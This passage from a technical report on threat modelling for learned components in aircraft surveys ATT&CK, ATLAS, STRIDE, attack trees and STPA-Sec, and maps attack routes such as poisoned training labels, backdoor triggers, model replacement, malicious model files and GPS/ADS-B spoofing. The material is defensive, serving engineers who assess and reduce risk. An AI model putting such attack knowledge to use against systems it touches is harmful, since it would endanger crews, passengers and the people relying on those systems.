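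MITRE describes the AI-related additions of October 2026 as "AI-focused and AI-enabled". In AI-enabled techniques, attackers use AI as a tool. Some of these were already in the April release. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* includes entries for querying public AI services to research a target and for generating content such as false documents or cloned voices. AI-focused techniques target AI systems themselves. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese security-news report, lists prompt injection and the theft of information through AI agents among the October additions. Both could matter in the office where developers build the runway detector. Neither is an attack on a vision model, so ATT&CK can complement a machine-learning catalogue but not replace it.

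Counting techniques is also a poor way to judge how dangerous an attacker is. Anthropic gave its maximum risk score of 100 to an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025, although the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk groups. They stood out because they had built an AI agent that could link the stages of an attack. Analysts who match every step to a catalogue entry could still underestimate how quickly an attacker might carry out the whole sequence.

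### Why a method still needs experts

*Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture* (Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reviewed several general methods, including STRIDE, for an EU-funded research project. It found that the methods could be applied to machine learning but had little practical value without experienced security experts, few of whom knew how attacks on learned models worked. Organisations including MITRE, NIST, Microsoft and the EU's cybersecurity agency had published frameworks to help, but these were inconsistent with one another and still required specialist knowledge.

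ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy have improved considerably since 2022, so the missing knowledge is now easier to look up. An aircraft team still has to combine knowledge of security, machine learning and flight safety, and few people know all three. Much of a method's value may come from giving specialists in these fields a shared diagram to discuss.

Marchal and colleagues also supply a checklist that suits this kind of discussion, grouping weaknesses into those of the learning algorithm, the supply chain, and the platforms used for training and deployment. The supply-chain group includes the software libraries that save trained models to files and load them again. In the runway detector, such a library might process every new model that a technician loads, but a diagram of the neural network would not include it.

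### STRIDE

Two Microsoft engineers, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, devised STRIDE in 1999. The name is a list of six kinds of threat:

- **Spoofing:** pretending to be another person or device.
- **Tampering:** changing data or code without permission.
- **Repudiation:** denying an action when no record can prove it.
- **Information disclosure:** revealing data to someone who should not have it.
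- **Denial of service:** making a system slow or unavailable.
- **Elevation of privilege:** gaining permissions that one should not have.

Analysts first draw a data-flow diagram, which shows processes, data stores, outside parties and the flows between them. They add *trust boundaries* wherever data passes between parts of the system with different levels of trust. Then they go through the diagram element by element. In a common version of the method, they consider all six threats for a process, but only tampering, disclosure and denial of service for a data flow. The procedure has a clear end, so a reviewer can easily check that the team has covered every element.

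Analysts applying STRIDE to the runway detector would quickly focus on the boundary between the laptop and the aircraft. They would ask whether someone could load an altered model (tampering), pass off another laptop as an approved one (spoofing), or do either without leaving a record (repudiation). They could easily miss a false runway painted on the ground, because the camera is genuine and nobody has altered the data it sends. An experienced analyst might draw the ground as an outside party and classify the paint as spoofing, but the standard procedure doesn't prompt analysts to do this.

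### STRIDE-AI and an attack-centred alternative

Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani proposed STRIDE-AI in 2022 to make STRIDE work better for machine learning. In their asset-centred method, analysts first list the information assets that developers use and produce, such as raw images, labels, test sets and trained parameters. They then carry out a *failure modes and effects analysis* on each asset, listing the ways it could fail and the consequences of each failure. Finally, they match the failures to the six STRIDE categories. Failure modes and effects analysis will be familiar to aircraft engineers, who have used it on hardware for decades.

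For the runway detector, analysts would treat the labels as an asset and might list "runway edges marked in the wrong place for one airport" as a failure mode. They would trace it to a careless or dishonest labelling contractor and classify the deliberate version as tampering. STRIDE-AI is good at finding weaknesses in development that an ordinary data-flow diagram of the aircraft would omit. But examining assets one at a time makes it easier to miss an attack that combines two, such as a backdoor that needs both poisoned images and a trigger beside the runway.

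Kumar and colleagues object that an asset-centred method may suit developers better than the organisations that buy their products. An airline, for instance, may never see the training images or labels. Kumar and colleagues instead propose an attack-centred method, with a ready-made diagram of how developers process data, build a model and deploy it. Analysts delete the steps that do not apply and consider known attacks on data, models and inputs at the remaining steps. Kumar and colleagues tried the method on two real AI-based products.

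A ready-made diagram saves work. The attack list keeps the analysis close to published research, but also limits it to what researchers had already tried. Kumar and colleagues, for example, consider model poisoning less likely than other attacks because it usually requires full access to the model's algorithms. That may be true of outsiders, but a supplier's own staff can have such access, and an aircraft manufacturer has to consider them.

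### Attack trees

The security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised attack trees in 1999. Analysts put the attacker's goal at the top and divide it into ways of achieving it, then divide each of those into smaller steps. The attacker needs only one of the branches below an OR node, but all of the branches below an AND node. Safety engineers use similar diagrams, called fault trees, to trace an accident to combinations of failures, so they can usually read an attack tree without training.

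Analysts can attach a cost to each step and work upwards. In the simplest version, where each step has its own cost,

cost(AND) = sum of the branches, and cost(OR) = the cheapest branch.

Suppose an attacker wants the runway detector to guide an aircraft towards the wrong strip of ground. The effort figures below are invented and in arbitrary units. The last column shows the effect of airport patrols that raise the effort of placing anything under the approach from 3 to 10.

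| Way to achieve the goal | Steps, all necessary | Cost | Cost with patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceive the camera | Design a false runway (5); place it under the approach (3) | 8 | 15 |
| Replace the model | Prepare an altered model (4); get it past the loading checks (9) | 13 | 13 |
| Plant a backdoor | Corrupt the training images (6); place the trigger under the approach (3) | 9 | 16 |

The cheapest attack costs 8 without patrols and 13 with them. The patrols make two attacks harder, which leaves replacing the model as the cheapest option, so any further money should probably go on the loading checks. STRIDE lists threats separately and would not show this shift. The tree also handles the backdoor well, because it keeps both necessary steps together.

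An attack tree contains only the branches its makers thought of. A team that had never heard of energy-latency attacks would leave them out, and the tree would look just as complete. The goal at the top also limits what the tree covers. This tree begins with guidance towards the wrong ground, so it has no place for an attack that makes the guidance disappear just before landing. The tree also doesn't show which of these attacks matter most for safety, unless someone has first chosen the goals from a list of hazards.

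### STPA-Sec

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to find hazards in complex systems. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. She and William Young extended it to deliberate attacks as STPA-Sec. The analysis has four steps:

1. The team agrees on the losses it wants to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them.
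2. It draws the *control structure*, which shows who or what controls each process, with the commands that go down and the feedback that comes back.
3. For each command, it looks for *unsafe control actions*. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because it is present when it should not be, because its timing or order is wrong, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long.
4. It works out how each unsafe control action could happen, through accident or attack.

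In the runway detector, the steering cue is a control action. Analysts would ask what happens if the computer gives a descent cue while the aircraft is lined up with a taxiway, gives the right cue two seconds late, or keeps showing a cue after the camera has lost sight of the runway. The last case might lead them to notice that the pilot cannot tell a fresh cue from an old one. None of the catalogues lists this design flaw, which could cause an accident with or without an attacker.

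Starting from control actions helps a safety case because every result is already linked to a hazard, and analysts can find a dangerous condition before anyone has invented an attack that causes it. Security staff may find the results frustratingly vague, though. They can't test or rate a cause such as "the model receives a misleading image" until a catalogue or a specialist supplies specific ways to produce such an image. STPA-Sec also gives analysts little reason to consider model theft, because copying a file changes nothing on the aircraft, even though the thief can use the copy to prepare a later attack.

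### Matching catalogues and methods to the work

A team analysing the runway detector could begin with STPA-Sec and use the most serious unsafe control actions as the goals of its attack trees. ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy would help it fill in the branches that involve the model, and ATT&CK would help with those that involve laptops and networks. It could use STRIDE for the maintenance connection and STRIDE-AI for the development process. A small team with a low-severity function might reasonably use only STRIDE and one machine-learning catalogue.

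None of these combinations establish how serious each attack is, so teams also need a rating scheme such as FRAME. Makers of cars and medical devices also have their own methods, which their regulators expect to see.

| Name | What it covers | What it leaves out | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catalogues** | | | |
| ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems, with case studies | Effects on a particular vehicle or device | To find known attacks and real examples |
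| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | Attacks on learned models, by goal, capability and knowledge | Ordinary computer intrusions; physical consequences | To work out what an attacker with given access could do |
| NIST draft, November 2026 | Attacks on AI systems, with emphasis on agents | A settled text, until NIST publishes the final version | To examine agents used in development or operation |
| OWASP lists | Ten leading problems each for machine learning and language models | Anything outside the ten; safety effects | For a first review or a talk with a supplier |
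| ATT&CK enterprise | Intrusions into offices, servers and cloud services | Most attacks on the model's behaviour | For development networks and maintenance laptops |
| ATT&CK industrial control | Attacks on equipment that controls physical processes | Attacks on learned models; conditions peculiar to flight | For ideas about how intrusions cause physical harm |
| **Methods** | | | |
| STRIDE | Threats to each process, store and data flow | Misleading scenes in front of a sensor, unless analysts draw them | When the team has a design with clear interfaces |
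| STRIDE-AI | Failures of data, labels and models during development | Attacks that combine assets; assets a buyer cannot see | When the developer does the analysis |
| ADMIn | Known attacks at each step of development and deployment | Attacks that researchers have not published | When a buyer needs a quick, repeatable review |
| Attack trees | Combinations of steps that achieve a chosen goal | Goals and branches nobody thought of | To compare routes and see what a safeguard changes |
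| STPA-Sec | Unsafe commands and their causes, with or without an attacker | Technical detail of attacks; theft with no immediate effect | Early in design, or when failure could injure people |

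## Mapping the system and its connections

Analysts should draw the system before they consult a catalogue of known attacks. A team that starts from the catalogue tends to look for places where those attacks would fit, and can miss a connection that the catalogue doesn't cover. The drawing should include the whole *attack surface*, meaning every point at which an attacker could affect the system. For a learned model, these points include the offices where developers build and update it.

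The runway detector has few connections in flight, so a hypothetical learned *traffic monitor* better shows what connectivity adds. The monitor reads the position reports of nearby aircraft, compares them with its own aircraft's position and warns the crew when a track looks wrong. Its manufacturer releases a new version every year, trained partly on recorded flights.

### What to draw

1. Start with the path from the outside world to the physical effect. For the traffic monitor, this runs from other aircraft's transmitters through the receiver, the software that prepares the data, the model and the cockpit display to the pilot.
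2. Add everything that can change the model: the training data, the people who label it, the training tools, the store of finished models and the equipment that loads them onto aircraft.
3. Write on each arrow what data it carries and who can alter that data.
4. Mark the trust boundaries, as for STRIDE, and name the check that enforces each one.
5. Follow the data that comes back from service, such as recorded flights and crew reports, and see whether any of it reaches the next training set.

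In the fourth step, a team may be unable to name a check. *From Models to Services* (2026) draws five trust boundaries around a language model that customers use over the internet. One of these should separate the developer's instructions, the user's requests and outside data, but no current model enforces it, because all three arrive as text in a single sequence. The traffic monitor has a similar problem if true and false position reports reach it in the same format.

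Another of the five boundaries lies between the customer and the provider. The customer hands over data and gets back only the provider's claims about which model ran. Most research avoids this problem by assuming the provider can be trusted. An airline that buys a trained model must also decide what evidence it would accept that the delivered file is the one the supplier tested.

A boundary can also appear in the design documents but be missing from the equipment. Biometric Update's *Federal audit finds major gaps in US aviation cybersecurity oversight* lists weak separation between networks and unchanged default passwords among the weaknesses behind reported incidents. Analysts should therefore check the design documents against the installed configuration.

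### The parts that stay on the ground

Much of the diagram of a machine-learning system covers offices and data centres. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording where each part of a model came from, provides useful terms. (It is unrelated to the MITRE catalogue of the same name.) *Artifacts* are the components of a model, including the dataset, the algorithm, the software framework, the settings and the weights. A *pipeline* is the sequence of operations that changes artifacts at one stage, such as training. The *ML system* is the hardware and software that runs the pipeline, including storage, login services and specialised processors.

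Analysts can draw artifacts as data stores and pipelines as processes, then note which machines run the pipelines. The machines matter because an intruder who controls the scheduling software could make a training run use the wrong dataset even if nobody can alter the approved one.

*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) lists model acceptance criteria among the assets of the training stage. Someone who lowers a pass mark could get a bad model accepted without touching its data. The paper also notes that training usually needs only to read the dataset. If the drawing shows that the training computer can write to the data store, the team can probably remove that permission so that an intruder on that computer can't use it to alter the images or labels.

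Model files can carry malicious code, as in ATLAS's Embed Malware entry. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes a malicious model file but has no access to the victim's computer. The code may run when the victim loads the model, trains it further or asks it for a prediction. An accuracy test could miss the code because it attacks the computer rather than the model's answers. If the map has an arrow from a public model store to a developer's computer, models downloaded that way therefore need a malware check as well as a check on their behaviour.

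The path that carries data from service back into training is easy to leave off the map, but attackers can exploit it, as with industrial intrusion detectors that operators retrain on plant data. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) describes the same weakness in brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn brain signals into commands, where an attacker could gradually make safety-critical behaviour worse. Aircraft models probably change less often, but Durand and colleagues' update cycle also depends on data from service. If those recordings are corrupted and the quality team also takes its test set from them, the new version could learn the error and still pass.

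### Networks inside the aircraft

Habler, Bitton and Shabtai (2022), in *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems*, surveyed the equipment of modern airliners and the known attacks on it. The three researchers, from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, follow an industry standard that divides an aircraft's networks into domains:

- The *aircraft control domain* contains the flight controls and other systems needed for safe operation, including smoke detectors. It has the strictest security requirements.
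- The *airline information services domain* supports the crew and the airline. It includes the server for the electronic flight bag, a computer or tablet that pilots use for flight planning and take-off calculations.
- The *passenger domain* provides entertainment and internet access, and connects to the devices that passengers bring aboard.

The separation is incomplete because some equipment has to serve more than one domain. The cabin services system carries the pilot's announcements, so it connects to both the entertainment system and the control network. A file server loads data into all three domains. The electronic flight bag connects to the passenger and airline networks, partly so it can still send problem reports when another link fails. Threat modellers can draw a boundary at each of these shared devices and ask what enforces it.

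A shared device does not by itself give a passenger a way to the flight controls. One security researcher claimed to have reached flight systems from a passenger seat, but avionics experts dispute this, and Habler and colleagues say the claim needs further experiments. A threat model should record such a path as possible and list what the attacker would still have to defeat.

The FAA has attached cybersecurity conditions to new airliner designs since the Boeing 787. Its 2024 rule proposal lists connections that can create vulnerabilities: loadable software, maintenance laptops, airport gate networks, public networks, wireless sensors, cellular networks, USB devices, satellite communications, portable devices such as electronic flight bags, and satellite-navigation data. This is a good checklist for the aircraft half of the system map, but the team has to add training data and labelling itself.

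Some system boundaries are physical locks, so a map that shows only cables and software would leave out the people who can reach a socket. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) requires owners of two business-jet models to fit locking features to certain network interfaces, because faults in the existing ones could let someone connect without approval. The order affects 1,313 aircraft on the US register, at an estimated cost of $887 each. The FAA first sent it directly to owners in July 2025 and skipped the usual public comment period because of the risk.

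### Messages and software from the ground

Two systems carry text between aircraft and the ground. ACARS (Aircraft Communications Addressing and Reporting System) carries short messages such as flight plans, weather and load figures. CPDLC (Controller Pilot Data Link Communications) lets controllers send instructions as text instead of by voice. Neither system reliably shows who sent a message, and Habler and colleagues report that ACARS was originally designed without security measures and that CPDLC lacks encryption.

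The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, reached a similar conclusion in September. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that an attacker could send a false message cancelling a clearance, and attributes the weakness to limits in authentication, encryption and protocol design. The FAA agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations.

These links matter for a learned model if it uses the data they carry. A model that estimates landing performance from a weight received over ACARS could give a dangerous estimate if it received a false weight, even while working as its developers intended. To carry out this kind of evasion attack, the attacker needs to get a believable message to the aircraft, by radio or through the company that relays the traffic, but doesn't need access to the model.

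Software takes another route, through technicians who install new programs, databases and airline settings from a disk or a wireless data loader. A new version of the traffic monitor would probably arrive the same way. Researchers have interfered with such updates by impersonating an authorised operator or getting physical access, and have altered a navigation database. An attacker with that access might replace the whole model, with no need to poison its training data. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020) had already listed malicious uploads and insecure supply chains among five sources of vulnerability in aircraft electronics.

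The flight bag is harder to control because pilots carry it around. It may join an airport's public Wi-Fi in the morning and connect to aircraft systems an hour later. Habler and colleagues cite surveys in which most airlines had no cybersecurity plan for their pilots' tablets.

### Position and surveillance signals

An aircraft works out its position from satellite navigation and broadcasts it through ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast) so controllers and other aircraft can track it. ADS-B has no authentication, encryption or check that a message has arrived unaltered. A person with a suitable radio can therefore add a "ghost" aircraft to a display, change a real aircraft's displayed track or jam the broadcasts. Two related services, which send weather and traffic information from the ground, have the same weaknesses.

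Older systems have similar problems. An attacker can overpower the radio beams of an instrument landing system, but must work near a guarded airport to do it. *Multilateration*, which locates a transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches several ground stations, resists false messages better because it does not use their content. However, spoofed satellite signals can disrupt the ground stations' timing, and coordinated transmitters can imitate a false position.

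Ordinary civil GPS signals are weak and have a published structure, which makes them easy to imitate. Europe's Galileo satellites now offer some protection against this. The European Commission (2025) announced that from 24 July 2025 they would add a digital signature to their standard navigation data, so that a suitable receiver can detect false data. Manufacturers are now building this check into commercial receivers, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). The signature does not protect against jamming (GeoConnexion, *New Galileo service adds another layer of protection against GNSS interference*). A threat model can count this protection only if the aircraft's own receiver performs the check.

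A false GPS position can affect several aircraft systems. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes how it can mislead the flight management system and cause errors to build up in the inertial reference system, which tracks movement with onboard sensors. Software that combines data from several sensors then has to interpret contradictory inputs, and in some aircraft the navigation systems can fail.

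The aircraft also broadcasts the error in its ADS-B position reports. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) uses sudden jumps in these positions as a sign of interference with satellite navigation. This is a particular problem for the traffic monitor, which compares its own position with its neighbours' reports. Both positions come from the same satellites, so one transmitter could corrupt both, but the two inputs look independent on a diagram that doesn't show where each position comes from.

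### Attacks that no network barrier stops

A *network-borne* attack uses a connection that accepts files, commands or logins, which the defender can protect with a firewall, a password or a signature check. A *sensor-borne* attack changes what a sensor measures. The sensor then sends a false measurement in the correct format, and the rest of the system accepts it because it is designed to use sensor measurements. Even perfect isolation of an aircraft's networks would not stop an attacker from misleading its camera with a false runway painted on the ground.

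Engineers can defend against sensor-borne attacks by checking the sensor against another that measures something different, or by limiting the harm a wrong output can do. Authentication also helps when the signal carries data. Galileo uses it and ADS-B could in principle, but light reflected from the ground cannot carry a signature.

The FAA's proposed rule covers "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions", a term that includes malware but excludes physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming. Satellite-navigation data is on the FAA's list of vulnerable connections, so the rule seems to cover spoofing. It probably doesn't cover painted patterns, so a team that maps only what the rule covers could miss some of the easiest attacks on a camera. In June, Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported that the FAA had not sent a final version of the rule for White House review and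 was still setting conditions case by case.

The table lists the main connections of an aircraft with learned components, along with the attack classes that matter for a learned model. Most of the radio and network entries draw on Habler and colleagues.

| Connection | Attack classes it opens | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Evasion; triggering a backdoor | Something in the camera's view |
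| Satellite navigation | Evasion through a false position; loss of availability through jamming | A transmitter that reaches the aircraft |
| ADS-B and similar broadcasts | Evasion with false traffic; loss of availability | A transmitter on the ground within range, or one on board |
| ACARS and CPDLC | Evasion, if the model uses the messages; loss of availability | A transmitter within range, or access to a relay company's network |
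| Electronic flight bag | Evasion through altered flight data; a possible route to other networks | The tablet itself, or a network it joins |
| Passenger network | Privacy attacks; a possible route inward | A seat or an infected device, plus a flaw in the equipment that separates the networks |
| Maintenance laptop or data loader | Replacement of the model; extraction by copying it | Control of the device, or a technician's permissions |
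| Flight data sent to the ground | Poisoning of the next version; privacy attacks | Influence over what the sensors record, or access to the transfer or storage |
| Training data and labels | Poisoning, including backdoors | A contributor's or labelling contractor's access |
| Training tools and model store | Poisoning; extraction; malicious code | A developer's account, or a published model that the team downloads |

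### Channels already under attack

Satellite navigation has by far the clearest record of attacks. According to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, about 1,700 a month. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month. The figures are not directly comparable because the first counts interference events and the second counts flights, and one transmitter can affect every aircraft that passes.

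Careen, in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, used flight data from IATA, the airlines' trade association, to report a 60% rise in GPS signal-loss events since 2023. The European Commission says users near the Baltic, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East experience position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without realising it.

Some incidents are well documented. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* describes three in the United States:

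- In 2012, a truck driver passing Newark Airport accidentally interfered with a GPS signal used to track departures.
- In 2022, spoofing near Dallas delayed more than 230 departures, and pilots had to use ground-based navigation and radar guidance.
- Also in 2022, jamming at Denver reduced the accuracy of aircraft navigation and affected onboard safety systems.

Estonia and Finland blame Russia for jamming in their region, which Moscow denies. Claims Journal's *US Aircraft Communications With FAA 'Incredibly Insecure,' Senator Says* (2026) mentions a 2025 incident involving a Spanish military jet carrying the country's defence minister.

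Interference can also reach aircraft that nobody was targeting. Careen notes that it spreads beyond conflict zones to ordinary commercial routes, and the truck driver at Newark had no hostile motive. An analyst who asks only who would want to attack the airline could therefore underrate the threat.

Careen also says that a GPS disruption doesn't leave an aircraft suddenly unable to navigate safely, because crews have procedures and other means of navigation. He wants authorities to keep ground-based aids as a backup until robust alternatives exist. A team designing a learned system can take an equivalent precaution by giving the model a safe way to respond when its position input disappears or stops making sense.

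There is less evidence of attacks on other channels. GAO describes the false clearance message as a possible attack, and most of Habler and colleagues' evidence on text links comes from researchers' demonstrations. GAO also found that the FAA cannot detect some threats in real time and can investigate incidents only after someone reports them. The FAA may therefore be missing some attacks, so an absence of reports is weak evidence that a channel is safe.

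### The aviation matrix

Habler and colleagues also built a matrix of aviation attacks in the style of ATT&CK. They reviewed aircraft systems to identify the assets, then collected published attacks on each one. They sorted those attacks by STRIDE category and worked out which capabilities each required. Finally, they grouped the specific attacks into general techniques and arranged these under nine tactics:

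| Tactic | Example technique |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Look up aircraft on public flight trackers |
| Initial Access | Enter through an airport's wireless network |
| Persistence | Infect a pilot's device |
| Discovery | Find out which devices are on a network |
| Lateral Movement | Spread from the passenger network to the airline network |
| Command and Control | Misuse a standard data link |
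| Evasion | Suppress alarms |
| Impair Supporting Communication | Disrupt contact with air traffic control |
| Impact | Manipulate what the pilot sees |

Impair Supporting Communication is their own addition to ATT&CK. It reflects how much an aircraft depends on outside services during a flight.

The survey's list of 26 attacker capabilities may be more useful for mapping than the matrix. It includes radio transmission, access to devices, prior knowledge, control of satellites and the attacker's position. Position can determine whether a sensor-borne attack is practical, but ordinary computer-security catalogues pay little attention to it. An attacker on the ground has little time to affect a fast, high aircraft. One on board has much longer but can carry only limited equipment, while one beside a runway can interfere with a landing but runs a considerable risk of arrest.

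The matrix describes intrusions better than false signals. Habler and colleagues tried it on one attack of each kind. In the first, the researcher Hugo Teso used ACARS to break into a flight management system in a laboratory, with original components bought on eBay. The tactics fit well because he gained access, looked for connected equipment and moved further in. The second attack, broadcasting a ghost aircraft, fits less well. Habler and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker doesn't need to advance into any network and doesn't try to hide, yet they still fill in Discovery and Lateral Movement.

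The survey by Habler and colleagues contains no technique aimed at a learned model. Deep learning appears there only as a way to detect abnormal air traffic. "Evasion" means avoiding detection, as it does in ATT&CK. The entry on supply chains covers tampered devices and software but not datasets or labels. Habler and colleagues call for research on attacks against autonomous aircraft systems, but their example, the MCAS stabilising system involved in several accidents, is conventional software.

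The journal version, *Assessing Aircraft Security* (Habler, Bitton and Shabtai, 2024), adds a review of countermeasures. Analysts can use the aviation matrix to find routes to a model's inputs and files, and ATLAS to find what an attacker who reaches them could do to the model. For the traffic monitor, the ghost aircraft comes from the aviation matrix and the Evade AI Model technique comes from ATLAS.

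### Common mapping errors

Engineers often begin with the aircraft's wiring and network diagrams, but a map based only on these does not show how a model was trained. To check for this gap, a team can choose one parameter file on the aircraft and trace it back to the recordings and labels used to produce it. The map is incomplete if it lists the file's origin only as "received from the data-science group".

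Airlines rely on outside firms for flight planning, maintenance services and satellite links, and a model developer may also depend on labelling contractors and public software libraries. Each needs its own box on the map, separate from the company, with a note of what it can change. A single box marked "supplier" would not distinguish a firm that can only read flight data from one that can load software.

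A diagram of the aircraft in flight may leave out temporary connections, such as a maintenance laptop that is connected for an hour a month. The team should also draw the aircraft at the gate and in the hangar.

A system map that omits the path from operation back to retraining can miss a way for false data to reach the model. If the traffic monitor's developers collect flight recordings from the eastern Baltic, some will probably contain false positions caused by interference. The people who caused it may never have heard of the traffic monitor. If the developers label those tracks as normal, the next version could learn to ignore the kind of jump it should report. To prevent this, the team needs to record where and when each flight took place, compare that with reports of interference, and decide who may approve the data for training.

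## Building attack scenarios and rating them

A system map shows where an attacker could get in, and a catalogue describes what attackers can do once inside. Analysts combine the two in attack scenarios, then rate the scenarios to decide which to test and defend against first. The ratings involve a lot of judgement, even when a computer calculates precise scores.

### Working back from a hazard

The hypothetical traffic monitor can illustrate the procedure.

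1. Choose a hazard from the safety engineers' list, such as "another aircraft converges with ours and the crew gets no warning".
2. Find the model outputs that could cause it. The monitor could classify a dangerous track as normal, give its warning too late or give no output at all.
3. Use the system map to find the connections through which an attacker could bring about each output.
4. Select techniques that those connections make possible and put them in order. ATT&CK usually supplies the steps against offices and networks, and ATLAS the steps against the model.
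5. Ask the safety engineers whether the hazard would really follow. Airliners normally carry a separate collision-avoidance system, so the scenario has to state whether that system is working.
6. Record each technique that the team considered and rejected, with the reason.

The result might look like this:

| Step | What happens | Source of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker tricks a developer into giving away a password | ATT&CK, Phishing (T1566) |
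| 2 | The attacker uses the developer's account to reach the recorded flights | ATT&CK, Valid Accounts (T1078) |
| 3 | The attacker relabels some abnormal tracks as normal | ATLAS, Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) |
| 4 | The manufacturer trains, tests and releases the next version | System map |
| 5 | Someone broadcasts false positions of the same kind | Aviation matrix |
| 6 | The monitor gives no warning, and the crew relies on a false picture of the traffic | Hazard list |

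Step 4 is probably the best place to stop the attack, although no catalogue lists it because the attacker does nothing in that step. If the quality team keeps its test recordings in a separate store, the new version should fail its tests. Step 5 may not need an attacker either, because ordinary interference with satellite navigation can produce similar false positions.

### Recording what the team rejected

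A reviewer who finds no mention of a technique cannot tell whether the team rejected it or forgot it. Listing the rejected techniques in a short table solves this problem.

| Rejected technique | Reason | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Countermeasures, such as adversarial stickers | The monitor has no camera | A later version adds one |
| Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Nobody outside the aircraft can query the model | The supplier offers the model as an online service |
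| Prompt injection | The monitor reads no text | Developers let a language-model agent prepare training data |
| Membership inference | Knowing which flights are in the training set does not change a warning | Someone shows that this knowledge helps with evasion |

Analysts have good reason to reject a scenario if the map contains no route for the attack, if the attack leads to no hazard, or if it requires access that would already let the attacker do something worse. The lack of a known precedent may justify a lower rating, but the scenario should stay in the analysis.

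### Starting from the catalogue

Analysts can also work forwards, taking each known attack and asking where it would apply. Shigol, Peled and colleagues did this in *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, which they presented in February 2026. They listed 15 threats, from jamming to fault injection, and rated the relevance of each to eight uses of machine learning in satellites as high, medium or low.

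A table like this is quick to make and shows at a glance which attacks the analysts considered. However, a mark in a cell doesn't describe an attack's route or effect, so mistakes are hard to see. Shigol and colleagues write that models for satellite images remain vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, but in their table they rate adversarial attacks as having low or no relevance to object detection and vision. Writing out the steps of such an attack would probably have exposed the contradiction.

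Working forwards from the attack catalogue can still reveal gaps in the hazard list. An analyst who reads about energy-latency attacks, which slow a model down, might find that the safety engineers never assessed a late warning. It therefore makes sense to build scenarios from hazards first, then check that every catalogue entry appears either in a scenario or in the table of rejected techniques.

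### Rating a scenario in aviation

Aviation security guidance combines the severity of a scenario's effect with its *level of threat*, a qualitative judgement of how open the system is to the attack given its existing protections. Analysts take the severity from the hazard assessment, using the same classes as for accidental failures. The more severe the effect, the lower the level of threat the team can accept. If the level is too high, designers add protections and the analysts rate the scenario again.

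Analysts usually judge an attack's feasibility by the access, knowledge, equipment and time it requires. Evaluators of secure computer products have used similar factors for decades. The table compares the poisoned update with a simpler scenario, in which an attacker only broadcasts false positions and hopes the monitor accepts them.

| Factor | False broadcasts alone | Poisoned update |
|---|---|---|
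| Access | A place within radio range of the aircraft | A developer's account, then a place within radio range |
| Knowledge | The public message format, and some idea of which tracks the monitor accepts | How developers label and test recorded flights |
| Equipment | A suitable transmitter | An ordinary computer and a transmitter |
| Time | The minutes for which the aircraft is in range | Up to a year, until the next release |

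A scenario is no more feasible than its hardest step, because the attacker must complete every step. Analysts should not average the steps' ratings, because a very easy step and a nearly impossible one would come out as "moderate". Where the attacker has several ways to carry out a step, analysts should rate the easiest.

The attacker's access also changes along the chain. After step 2 of the poisoned update, an outsider has the permissions of an employee. An analyst who rates step 3 as if the attacker were still outside the company will overestimate the scenario's difficulty.

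### Why a frequency is not enough

An estimate of attacks per year cannot reliably replace these judgements, because the frequency of attacks depends partly on the defences and can change when they do. Suppose attackers try to alter the training data ten times a year, five times through a labelling contractor and five times with stolen passwords. If the manufacturer blocks the route through the contractor, a calculation that treats attacks like engine failures would predict five attempts the following year. But attackers can change routes, so they might make all ten attempts with stolen passwords.

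Counts of past attacks are useful evidence that somebody has the means and the motive to attack, but they are much less useful for predicting what attackers will do after the manufacturer changes the system.

### What a risk matrix hides

Teams often show their ratings in a *risk matrix*, a grid with feasibility along one side and severity along the other. The ratings are *ordinal*, meaning that they rank scenarios but do not measure how far apart they are. Some teams still number the levels from 1 to 5 and multiply them, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

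| | Feasibility level | Severity level | Score with levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Score with levels numbered 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario X | Second | Fifth | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 7 = 14 |
| Scenario Y | Third | Third | 3 × 3 = 9 | 5 × 5 = 25 |

Both sets of numbers keep the levels in the same order, but X ranks first under one set and Y under the other. A table that assigns a decision to each combination of levels avoids the multiplication, though someone still has to justify each decision.

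Wide rating categories can hide large differences, since "difficult" could cover both an attack that takes two months and one that takes five years. A low rating may mean that testers tried the attack and failed, or that nobody looked into it, so the team should record its confidence and evidence next to each rating.

A matrix also rates each scenario separately. If six scenarios with moderate ratings all begin with the same maintenance laptop, the laptop is more important than any one rating suggests.

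### How FRAME calculates a score

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates much of the rating process. It scores each type of attack on a model from 0 to 10. It is meant for engineers who know their own system well but are not experts in attacks on machine learning.

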